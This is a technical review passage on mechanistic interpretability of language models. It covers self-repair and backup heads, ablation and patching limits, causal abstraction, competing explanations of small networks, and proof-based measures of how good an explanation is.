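Two studies from 2026 describe self-repair differently. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to dormant backup heads and offer a way to find them. They measure the damage from removing a head from the intact model, then repeat the measurement after removing the name movers. Removing a backup should do much more damage the second time.

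Ranking heads by this increase recovered the eight known backups with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.67. Removing the name movers reduced the right name's lead from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the team held the backups at their normal output, the lead fell by a further 0.57, so the extra contribution helps preserve the answer. The evidence beyond this circuit is weaker, because the ranking's correlation with measured repair averaged 0.12 in twelve tests on various kinds of head.

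Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating parts were active all along. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. They then varied those neurons' signal on a scale λ, where 1 is its normal value, −1 is its value for the opposite statement and 0 is halfway between. Within that range, the contribution E of a later unit was close to a straight line:

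E(λ) = own + γλ

If own is −0.5 and γ is −1, the unit contributes −1.5 normally and −0.5 when λ is 0. It appears to repair 1.0 of the damage, although the same formula applies in both cases. Ahmad and colleagues call such a unit a counterweight. Of the 81 later units they tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the formula, and all seven were counterweights.

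Ahmad and colleagues propose this as the single explanation of self-repair, but their evidence is too narrow to establish that. Outside GPT-2 small, they studied one task and selected units whose output vectors had a clear link to words for truth or falsity. Still, Gong and colleagues' results also fit a gradual response better than a switch. The backups already contributed 0.57 before the removal, and their contribution grew as the researchers removed more name movers.

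Some circuits seem to have no backups. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the circuits that four models use for the concept of animacy, searched what was left, and found no compact replacement. But the search started from importance scores computed on the intact models. Gong and colleagues found that the same scoring method did little better than chance (0.58) at finding the name-mover backups, so the search could easily have missed backups for the animacy circuits too.

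### Why counterfactual tests miss causes

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) traces the difficulty to the counterfactual theory of causation behind these experiments. On this theory, which the philosopher David Lewis formalised, an event depends on a cause if the event would not have happened without it. Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, both rocks hit at the same moment, and either would have broken it alone. The bottle would still have broken if either rock had been missing, so its breaking depends on neither. Philosophers call this overdetermination.

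Applied to a network, the argument runs as follows:

1. A single knockout identifies a component as a cause only if the output changes without it.
2. When two components are each enough to produce the output, removing either one leaves the output unchanged.
3. Single knockouts therefore identify neither component, even though removing both would change the output.

The argument applies to both ablation and patching, because each compares the network with and without one component's normal activity. Backups are somewhat easier to find than simultaneous causes, because once researchers know the main component, they can remove it and search again, as Wang and colleagues did. With simultaneous causes, they have no known main component to remove first.

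Mueller notes, however, that as of 2024 nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that the effects of similar components usually add up, so each has a measurable effect of its own. Removal is more likely to reveal the effects of heuristic neurons in the last layers, which add directly to the logits, than those of earlier neurons, whose effects pass through the thresholds of later ones.

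A partial remedy is to run two tests, one that corrupts a single component in a normal run and one that restores a single component in a run where everything else is corrupted. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) show in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* that corrupting one component misses cases where either of two is enough (OR), while restoring one misses cases where both are necessary (AND). In GPT-2 small's name task, the OR connections they found came almost exclusively from heads with the same function.

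Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, express the gap between the two tests as an interaction:

effect of corrupting = effect of restoring + interaction

The interaction measures how much a component's effect depends on the rest of the network. The next table applies the formula to simple cases, counting a right output as 1 and a wrong one as 0. In the additive case, the output is the sum of the two components' contributions.

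| Arrangement | Effect of corrupting one | Effect of restoring one | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two is enough | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Both are necessary | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Each adds 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Any three of five are enough | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row is the five-neuron example scored by its answer. Corrupting one neuron leaves four intact, which is enough to get the answer right. Restoring one when all five are corrupted doesn't recover the answer, because too many are still missing. Neither test shows an effect, and the interaction is also zero. Using both directions therefore helps with pairs, but it can miss the larger groups one would expect in a bag of heuristics.

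### Removing groups, keeping groups and averaging

Removing several components at once would reveal this redundancy, but there are too many possible groups to test them all. Nikankin and colleagues' circuit for each operation has 3,200 neurons, which form about 5.1 million pairs and 5.5 billion sets of three. Researchers therefore have to guess which neurons belong together, usually from what the neurons seem to do, and they will miss any group that doesn't match their guess.

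Wang and colleagues used group removal to test whether their 26-head circuit was complete. They removed the same set of heads, K, from the circuit C and from the full model M, and compared the remaining performance F:

incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

A complete circuit should score close to zero for every subset K of its heads, but 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave low scores. A step-by-step search for the worst case found a set that scored 3.09, compared with the full model's normal performance of 3.56. The sets found this way usually mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious meaning, so they would have been hard to guess.

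The damage from removing a group can also be hard to interpret. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that removing all 144 heads reduced the right name's lead by 3.68, while removing only the 26 in the circuit reduced it by about 4.7. Presumably, some of the other heads reduce the lead further when the circuit is removed.

Keep-only tests, including the usual faithfulness test, show whether a chosen set of components is sufficient, while knockouts show whether it is necessary. In the five-neuron example, any three neurons pass a keep-only test, so ten different sets of three would each look like a perfect explanation. Similarly, in GPT-2 small, a smaller circuit without the backups came within 0.1 of the full model's performance, while the more complete circuit of 26 heads was 0.46 away. Choosing a circuit by keep-only score alone would have favoured the less complete one.

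Applying both tests to the same set is more informative. Feucht and colleagues did this with Llama's 28 addition neurons, and Naganna and colleagues did it with the neurons shared across formats. In both cases, the other neurons in the layers tested could not make up for the loss of the chosen ones. Neither pair of tests shows how redundant the neurons within the chosen group are.

A third option is to average a component's effect over many subsets of the others. Neuron Shapley, a 2020 method that Gong and colleagues discuss, does this with a formula from game theory for dividing credit among team members. If the neurons in the five-neuron example were removed one by one in every possible order, the third removal would always change the answer. Each neuron comes third in a fifth of the orders, so each receives a fifth of the credit.

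This is fairer than calling all five unimportant, but the average hides how the components work together. Two components get half the credit each whether either one is sufficient or both are necessary, even though removing one has no effect in the first case and destroys the answer in the second. Averaging also takes many runs, because the number of subsets doubles with each added component.

### How the replacement value changes the result

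Whether a component looks necessary also depends on what researchers replace it with. In the five-neuron example, suppose that each neuron's average activity over many arithmetic problems is 60% of its activity on this problem. If researchers set three neurons to zero (zero ablation), the right answer's score falls to 2, below the rival's 2.5, and the model fails. This suggests that any three are necessary. If they instead set all five to their averages (mean ablation), the right answer still wins with a score of 3, which suggests that the model can do without all five.

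The result of mean ablation also depends on which prompts researchers average over. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three different names, because averaging over the original sentences would have preserved the information that one name appears twice.

Zero can also be far from neutral. Ahmad and colleagues express any replacement value v as a dose on their scale:

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

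Here m is the midpoint between the neuron's activities on the two opposite statements, and Δ is its activity on the opposite statement minus its activity on the current one. Suppose a neuron has activity 3 for a true statement and 1 for its false opposite. For the true statement, m is 2 and Δ is −2, so setting the neuron to zero gives λ = −2, which reverses the signal and doubles its strength. For the false statement, Δ is 2, so setting the neuron to zero gives λ = 2, which doubles the signal without reversing it. Replacing the activity with the midpoint, 2, would remove the signal in both cases.

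The average over a whole dataset is often close to neutral, but not for every pair. For example, if the two activities are 2.6 and 2.4, a dataset average of 2 gives λ = −5 for the first statement. Because of the rescaling step, zeroing a head that supports the right answer can also raise that answer's logit, as Rushing and Nanda found for a last-layer head in one Pythia model.

### Testing only the problems a model gets right

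Most of these studies keep only prompts that the model answers correctly. This is reasonable for studying how the model succeeds, but it also affects which components look necessary. If the rival in the five-neuron example scores 4.5 instead of 2.5, removing any one neuron changes the answer. If the rival scores 5.5, the model is already wrong and the study excludes the problem. Excluding the problems where support was too weak makes the model look more robust than it is.

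The filter also hides components that cause mistakes. When accuracy starts at 100%, removing a harmful neuron can't raise it.

The effect is largest when a model gets most problems wrong. Llama-3.2-1B, one of the smaller models that Naganna and colleagues studied, solved only 21% of 2,520 multiplication problems written in symbols, but 73% of those written in Python code. The neurons that look important for symbols were identified using only the problems the model solved, so some differences between the symbol and Python circuits may reflect which problems passed the filter. Nikankin and colleagues' subtraction circuit for Pythia-6.9B is based on an even smaller share of problems, because that model solved only 4% of subtractions.

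Researchers could reduce the problem by grouping correct answers by how far each leads the next most likely answer. If single knockouts change the answer only when the lead is small, the neurons' contributions probably add up as in the five-neuron example. If single knockouts have little effect even on the logits, backups or thresholds are more likely.

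## Which forms of explanation suit distributed and redundant computation

How good an explanation is depends partly on what people want to predict with it. In the five-neuron example, ten different sets of three neurons would each pass as a complete explanation. A researcher can avoid choosing among them by describing the neurons' total instead. The model answers correctly whenever the total is above 2.5, which is enough to predict the result of removing any combination of neurons. But the total leaves out what each neuron responds to, so it can't show which sums a particular neuron affects.

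### Five ways to explain the same addition

Researchers could use at least five ways to explain how a Llama model adds two small numbers. They could list its rules, identify a few variables and how they affect one another, describe shapes in its activity, record how evidence adds up across its parts, or prove a lower limit on its accuracy.

| Form | What it lets a reader predict | What it omits | Length for addition |
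|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogue of rules with weights | Which answers gain support, and which problems suffer when a rule's neurons are missing | Any recipe that connects the rules | 3,200 neurons in Nikankin and colleagues' circuit |
| Causal model | The answer after someone swaps a quantity, such as the sum, between prompts | Mistakes, and how the network computes the sum | One equation, plus about 65,500 numbers that locate the sum |
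| Geometric description | Which wrong answers also score well, such as those off by 100 | Rules that don't follow the circles | Six periods, plus about 49,000 numbers for their directions |
| Account of how evidence adds up | How confident the model is, and how much damage it can take | What each part responds to | An average and a spread for each group of parts |
| Proof of a bound | The lowest possible accuracy over a whole range of problems | Which problems go wrong | Up to one run of the model per problem |

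The causal model and the geometric description can be stated briefly, for example as "sum = a + b". Most of the length of a full explanation is in the numbers that connect these statements to the network. *Arithmetic in the Wild* used 16 directions to locate the sum in plain addition, and each direction is a list of 4,096 numbers. The six circles need two directions each.

An account of how evidence adds up can be much shorter. Suppose that N neurons each add μ on average to the right answer's lead over its closest rival, and that their contributions vary independently with a standard deviation of σ. Then

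lead ≈ Nμ ± σ√N

With 100 neurons, μ = 0.03 and σ = 0.1, the lead is 3 ± 1, and the model fails on about 0.1% of problems. Removing a random half of the neurons reduces the lead to 1.5 ± 0.7 and raises the failure rate to about 2%. This prediction doesn't require knowing what any neuron responds to, but it will be wrong if later parts of the network compensate for the missing neurons or if the neurons' contributions rise and fall together.

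We can prove exactly how accurate a model is at adding two numbers from 0 to 99 by running it on all 10,000 sums, but we learn nothing about its method this way. We can learn about the method from a proof only when the proof is much shorter than checking every case.

### Rules as the unit of explanation

*(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is*, a LessWrong post by Sodium (2024), proposes a catalogue of heuristics as a general form of explanation for neural networks. According to its heuristics hypothesis, a network's computation consists of many simple, local functions, such as a yes-or-no condition, a piece of arithmetic or a table lookup, whose outputs later layers use. Sodium calls all these functions heuristics, even those that never make a mistake. The hypothesis also holds that a network handles new problems by combining its heuristics in ways that did not occur in training, and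 that it may plan or search, using heuristics to do so.

Sodium wants researchers to study these rules first and features second. Many researchers worry whether their tools find a network's "true" features, which nobody can split further, such as "red" and "triangle" rather than "red triangle". On the heuristics hypothesis, a rule about red triangles is acceptable if the whole set of rules is faithful, complete, minimal and comprehensible. Several different sets may meet these conditions for the same answer. The three-neuron sets in the example would not, because a complete account must include the other two neurons, which also contribute.

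The post distinguishes three grades of success. Weak success means breaking down a single run of the model, such as computing 36 + 59 = 95, into perhaps a thousand to a million heuristics (a range Sodium admits to making up). Such a list may reveal nothing about how the model handles other inputs. Medium success covers a whole task, such as addition, and strong success covers every heuristic in the model. On this scale, an attribution graph for one prompt is an attempt at weak success, and Nikankin and colleagues' circuits are an attempt at medium success.

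Sodium also states the main objection to the hypothesis. One can break down any computation into heuristics if the bag is large enough, so no finding could count against the claim that a network is made of them. Sodium replies that people should also be able to understand the breakdown, a claim that could turn out to be false.

A commenter answered that this doesn't follow from the hypothesis, since a computer is close to impossible to understand gate by gate even though each logic gate is easy to understand. Sodium thought that AI tools could help interpret the heuristics and that nobody would need to understand so many at once. The commenter suggested adding limits to the hypothesis, such as requiring each heuristic to depend on fewer than five earlier ones, but Sodium preferred to wait for more experiments.

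Another exchange under the post shows why such limits matter. A commenter cited tests in which language models decoded text with each letter shifted along the alphabet. The models did especially well with a shift of 13, which is common online, but also did better than expected with a shift of 1, which is rare. The commenter took the second result as evidence of a general procedure that works best when it needs few steps. Sodium replied that heuristics that each move a letter by one place, and that combine only to a limited extent, would produce the same pattern. Both descriptions fit the results, and without a limit on how heuristics combine, they may be equivalent.

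### Replacing many neurons with a few variables

*Causal Abstraction* (2023) compares neural networks to the weather or an economy, because all of them involve large numbers of small, densely connected variables. A meteorologist describes a storm by its pressure and wind speed and ignores the individual molecules. Causal abstraction is a theory of when such a replacement is legitimate. The simple model and the detailed system have to respond in the same way when someone interferes with them. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the condition as

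τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L is the network, H is the simpler algorithm, and i is a change to the network. The map τ translates the network's state into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω translates i into a matching change to the algorithm. If we change the network, run it and translate the result, we must get the same values as when we make the matching change to the algorithm and run that.

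Suppose H adds column by column and has a variable for the carry. Copying the carry from 47 + 15 into 34 + 23 changes the second answer from 57 to 67. Researchers then make the same swap inside the network, at the place where τ locates the carry. If the network's answer also becomes 67, the network behaves like H in this case. They repeat the swap for many pairs of problems and report the share that give the predicted answer, called interchange intervention accuracy.

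Causal abstraction suits distributed computation because a variable doesn't have to belong to one neuron. Geiger and colleagues discuss a network that judges whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. Earlier work could not find the algorithm's intermediate results in any groups of the network's neurons, but found them after rotating the axes that describe a layer's activity, so that each variable became a combination of many neurons. Causal abstraction can also handle some kinds of redundancy. In the five-neuron example, the total can be treated as a single variable, which makes the neurons parts of one cause instead of five competing causes.

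An equation such as "sum = a + b" can't account for a model's mistakes. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) proposes applying different causal models to different inputs, and using a model with no internal variables for the inputs they can't explain. That fallback model is always faithful because it makes no claims about the inside of the network, so the study also measures the strength of a hypothesis by counting the examples it explains with some internal structure at a given level of faithfulness. For GPT-2 small on arithmetic and logic tasks, combined models gave stronger hypotheses than the original ones at every level of faithfulness.

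### What an unrestricted map can do

The condition puts no limit on how complicated τ may be. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without a limit, any algorithm for a task fits any network that meets five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
2. Different inputs produce different states in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
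3. For every possible answer, each layer has some state that leads to it.
4. The network has enough room, in the right order, for the algorithm's steps.
5. The network solves the task.

In outline, the map can carry out the algorithm itself. Suppose a network adds without using a carry. Its state for 34 + 23 is unique, so a complicated enough map can identify the problem from that state and compute that the carry is 0. To "set the carry to 1", the map only has to supply a state that the remaining layers turn into 67. The swap then gives the predicted answer even though the network never used a carry.

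Sutter and colleagues also found such maps in practice. They used Wang and colleagues' task of choosing the right name to end a sentence, with Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters. Some of their maps were linear and could only rotate the axes, while others were small neural networks. The most complex maps fitted a simple algorithm perfectly to models of every size before training, when the weights were still random. They also fitted it, somewhat less accurately, to two trained models that had never learned the task. For the largest model, the fit of the linear maps followed the model's progress on the task much more closely and came near perfect only once training was complete.

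Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that a network stores in some other way, but those who allow any map can make everything fit. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose a middle ground. *Parasite Features* (2026) found that even some linear maps can link causally unrelated features so that together they imitate the variable researchers are looking for. With a more flexible map, the gender of a sentence's subject could appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that perfect agreement under interventions does not show where the network stores each variable.

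Sutter and colleagues did detect a weakness in the complex maps. A map fitted using some names did badly on sentences with other names.

### Implementing an algorithm and being explained by it

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and keep the broad definition. In their view, a network that fits an algorithm under some complicated map does implement it in a minimal sense, because the map lets us control the network through the algorithm's variables. But the algorithm may still explain very little. People usually want to know what a network will do on problems they haven't tried, after more training, or on a task whose boundaries are vague, and they rarely want to explain only a fixed list of answers from one network.

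An algorithm helps with these questions only if it describes states that the network itself uses, so that the network handles new inputs by the same procedure. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a child who compares two shapes, compares two faces, and then checks whether the two results agree. If the child really uses this method, it should also work with arrows in place of faces, provided the child can tell up from down. Similarly, a map that locates the carry in sums up to 50 should also locate it in sums from 51 to 99, which it will fail to do if it merely matches the problems used to fit it.

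The evidence from Llama passes a demanding version of this test. *Arithmetic in the Wild* fitted the directions for plain addition and for months separately, yet could still move a sum from one task to the other. A map that had only memorised swaps within each task would not be expected to work between them.

Predictive value can also be a reason to prefer a less accurate algorithm. Suppose a network adds correctly except for one pair of numbers. An algorithm that includes the exception fits the network perfectly, but the plain addition algorithm is simpler, probably predicts more about new cases, and lets us describe the exception as a mistake. Geiger and colleagues argue that researchers must sometimes prefer the less accurate description if they want to say that a network misrepresents something.

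Sutter and colleagues also conclude that generalisation should play a crucial role, so the two teams differ mainly on whether "implements" is a useful word for a fit that doesn't generalise. The reply gives no general rule for choosing maps. Geiger and colleagues expect the right restriction to vary with the kind of network and task, so each new case needs its own evidence that the map works on examples it was not fitted to.

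### Many valid explanations of one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual tests identify only one explanation, even in a tiny network. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network is small enough for an almost complete search.

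A search for circuits in a network that computes XOR found 85 that each computed it perfectly alone. On average, there were 536 consistent ways to label each circuit's neurons as logic gates. A search in the other direction started from two of the 56 formulas for XOR that could fit in the network. It found a total of 159 ways to place these two formulas in the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy.

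Larger networks had far more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 when Méloux and colleagues started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started with formulas. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. Language models also have to use the same neurons for many tasks, which may reduce the number for them too, but Méloux and colleagues did not test any language models.

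Some of this variety probably comes from the kind of label they allowed. Consider an invented neuron with these activities:

| Inputs | 0 and 0 | One 0 and one 1 | 1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The neuron is an OR gate if we count any activity above 0.3 as "on", and an AND gate if we set the threshold at 0.7. Both labels are consistent, but we don't have to choose between them if we describe the neuron as counting the 1s. A wave-like neuron in Llama can look like a remainder rule for much the same reason. Many of the 85 circuits may also be overlapping parts of one redundant mechanism, because the team tested whether each circuit was sufficient by itself. These points don't account for the whole result, since two different formulas also passed the stricter test with interventions.

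Méloux and colleagues leave open whether an explanation needs to be unique. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian versions of mechanics, which start from different basic quantities and give the same predictions. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network could likewise accept several explanations, as Sodium does. Simplicity would not settle which explanation to choose, because it did not single one out in the experiments.

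Having several explanations is harmless as long as they give the same predictions for experiments nobody has run yet. But the catalogue of rules and the Fourier account of Llama give different predictions for what happens when someone reverses certain neurons, so researchers have good reason to ask which is correct.

### Proofs that reward understanding

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measure the quality of an explanation by using it to prove how well a model performs. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP layer, to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. The networks averaged 99.92% accuracy. The head gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention for each increase of 1 in its value, so most of the attention goes to the largest number, which the head then copies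 to the output.

To turn this explanation into a proof, the researchers assume that every part of the network it doesn't cover reduces accuracy as much as possible. They then calculate the accuracy the network must still achieve. If the explanation is poor, the parts it doesn't cover could reduce accuracy a lot, so the guaranteed accuracy is low. The researchers measure the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations needed to check it.

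| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 2⁴⁷, about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵, about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full account of attention and copying | 2²¹, about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding up errors | 2²¹, about 2 million | 34.9% |

The 95.3% proof relies on a property of this type of network. For the input 12, 30, 50, 41, one only has to check inputs that end in 41 and contain 50 and at most one of 12 and 30. If the network gets all of those right, it must also get the original right. This makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. Using the full account makes the proof another 16 times shorter but lowers the guarantee by 25 points, because that account describes the network only approximately.

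The proofs in the last two rows of the table are about the same length, so the gap between their guarantees comes from how well each proof uses what the researchers know. Gross and colleagues also used proofs of the same type to compare networks. The guarantee tended to be higher in networks whose attention depended more purely on the size of the numbers, as the explanation assumes. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends this method for judging any explanation of a network's mechanism, however researchers found it, because it tests accuracy and simplicity together.

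Redundancy can make such a proof easier. In the five-neuron example, a proof can leave out any two neurons as long as they never lower the right answer's score, because the other three are enough for the right answer to outscore the rival. Any of the ten sets of three works, so the proof avoids the problem of choosing among them that arose for circuits.

### Small errors in thousands of parts

Computation spread over many parts is much harder to handle, because the errors in describing each part can add up. Gross and colleagues ran into this problem even in their small networks. The attention scores come from multiplying several matrices, and replacing the product with its single strongest pattern caused little error. But when they simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, the limit on the total error was orders of magnitude too large, which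 made the guarantee useless.

The same thing would happen with a long catalogue of rules. Suppose that a catalogue describes 3,200 neurons and that each description is off by 0.01 in its effect on the right answer's lead. In the worst case, the errors all have the same sign and add up to 32, which is larger than any realistic lead. If they are independent and as likely to be positive as negative, their total is typically about 0.01 × √3,200, or 0.57. A proof that has to allow for the worst case could therefore guarantee nothing, even if the model is right almost every time.

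Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why such errors don't accumulate. They suggest that future work could estimate the typical case instead of guaranteeing the worst case. The resulting explanation would resemble the account of how evidence adds up, and it would need evidence that the errors are close to independent.

A proof can avoid much of this problem when one formula covers many parts of the network. The integral that Yip and colleagues found lets a proof treat all the neurons with the same frequency together, without running the network on every pair of numbers. In the cases where the integral fitted well, the median proved limit on the relative error was 40%, about half of the 85% that a naive argument gives. A proof based on a catalogue of unrelated rules would still have to deal with each rule separately.

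Researchers could test whether a short recipe underlies a bag of heuristics by building one proof from the full list of rules and another from the proposed recipe, then comparing the proofs' lengths and guarantees. If the recipe's proof is much shorter and its guarantee nearly as good, the recipe captures most of what the list contains. Neither team tried this on a language model, where the many layers would make the errors harder to control.

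### No short explanation, or the wrong variables

When researchers can't find a short, faithful account of a network, either no such account exists or they are describing the network in the wrong terms. Two of the cases covered so far fit the second explanation. Linear probes read Othello-GPT's board poorly until Nanda and colleagues relabelled the discs as "mine" and "yours". The 512 neurons of the modular-addition network looked like a black box until Yip and colleagues sorted them by preferred angle. In both cases, a change of variables made the description of the same network much shorter.

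A simple count supports the other view. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ tables of 10,000 yes-or-no answers but fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ descriptions shorter than 1,000 bits, so almost all such tables have no description that short. Trained networks are far from random tables, and Geiger and colleagues cite evidence that networks tend to learn compressed solutions. But language models learn from text full of irregular facts. If the subtraction neuron that promotes 96, 192 and 384 does so because people happen to write those numbers together, no theory of subtraction would predict it.

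The claim that no good description exists is easier to refute than the claim that one does. A single good description is enough to refute the first claim, while a failed search is only weak evidence against the second, since no general method can find the shortest description of a system. Existing evidence may also be biased towards lists of rules, because simple heuristics are easier to find than complex structures, as Sodium acknowledges.

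Llama-3-8B correctly answers 97% of addition problems with two numbers from 0 to 300. If that rate holds for all 90,601 such problems, the formula a + b and a table of about 2,700 wrong answers completely describe its behaviour. An account of the mechanism justifies its length if it predicts some of those errors or what happens when someone changes the network.

The rule that models look only one column ahead for a carry does well by this standard, because it takes one sentence to state and predicts which sums the models tend to get wrong. For addition, it seems reasonable to expect a short account of most of the computation and a longer list of exceptions, much as English has one rule for most past tenses and a list of irregular verbs. The list may be much longer for division, where some of Llama's neurons promote answers with no known connection.
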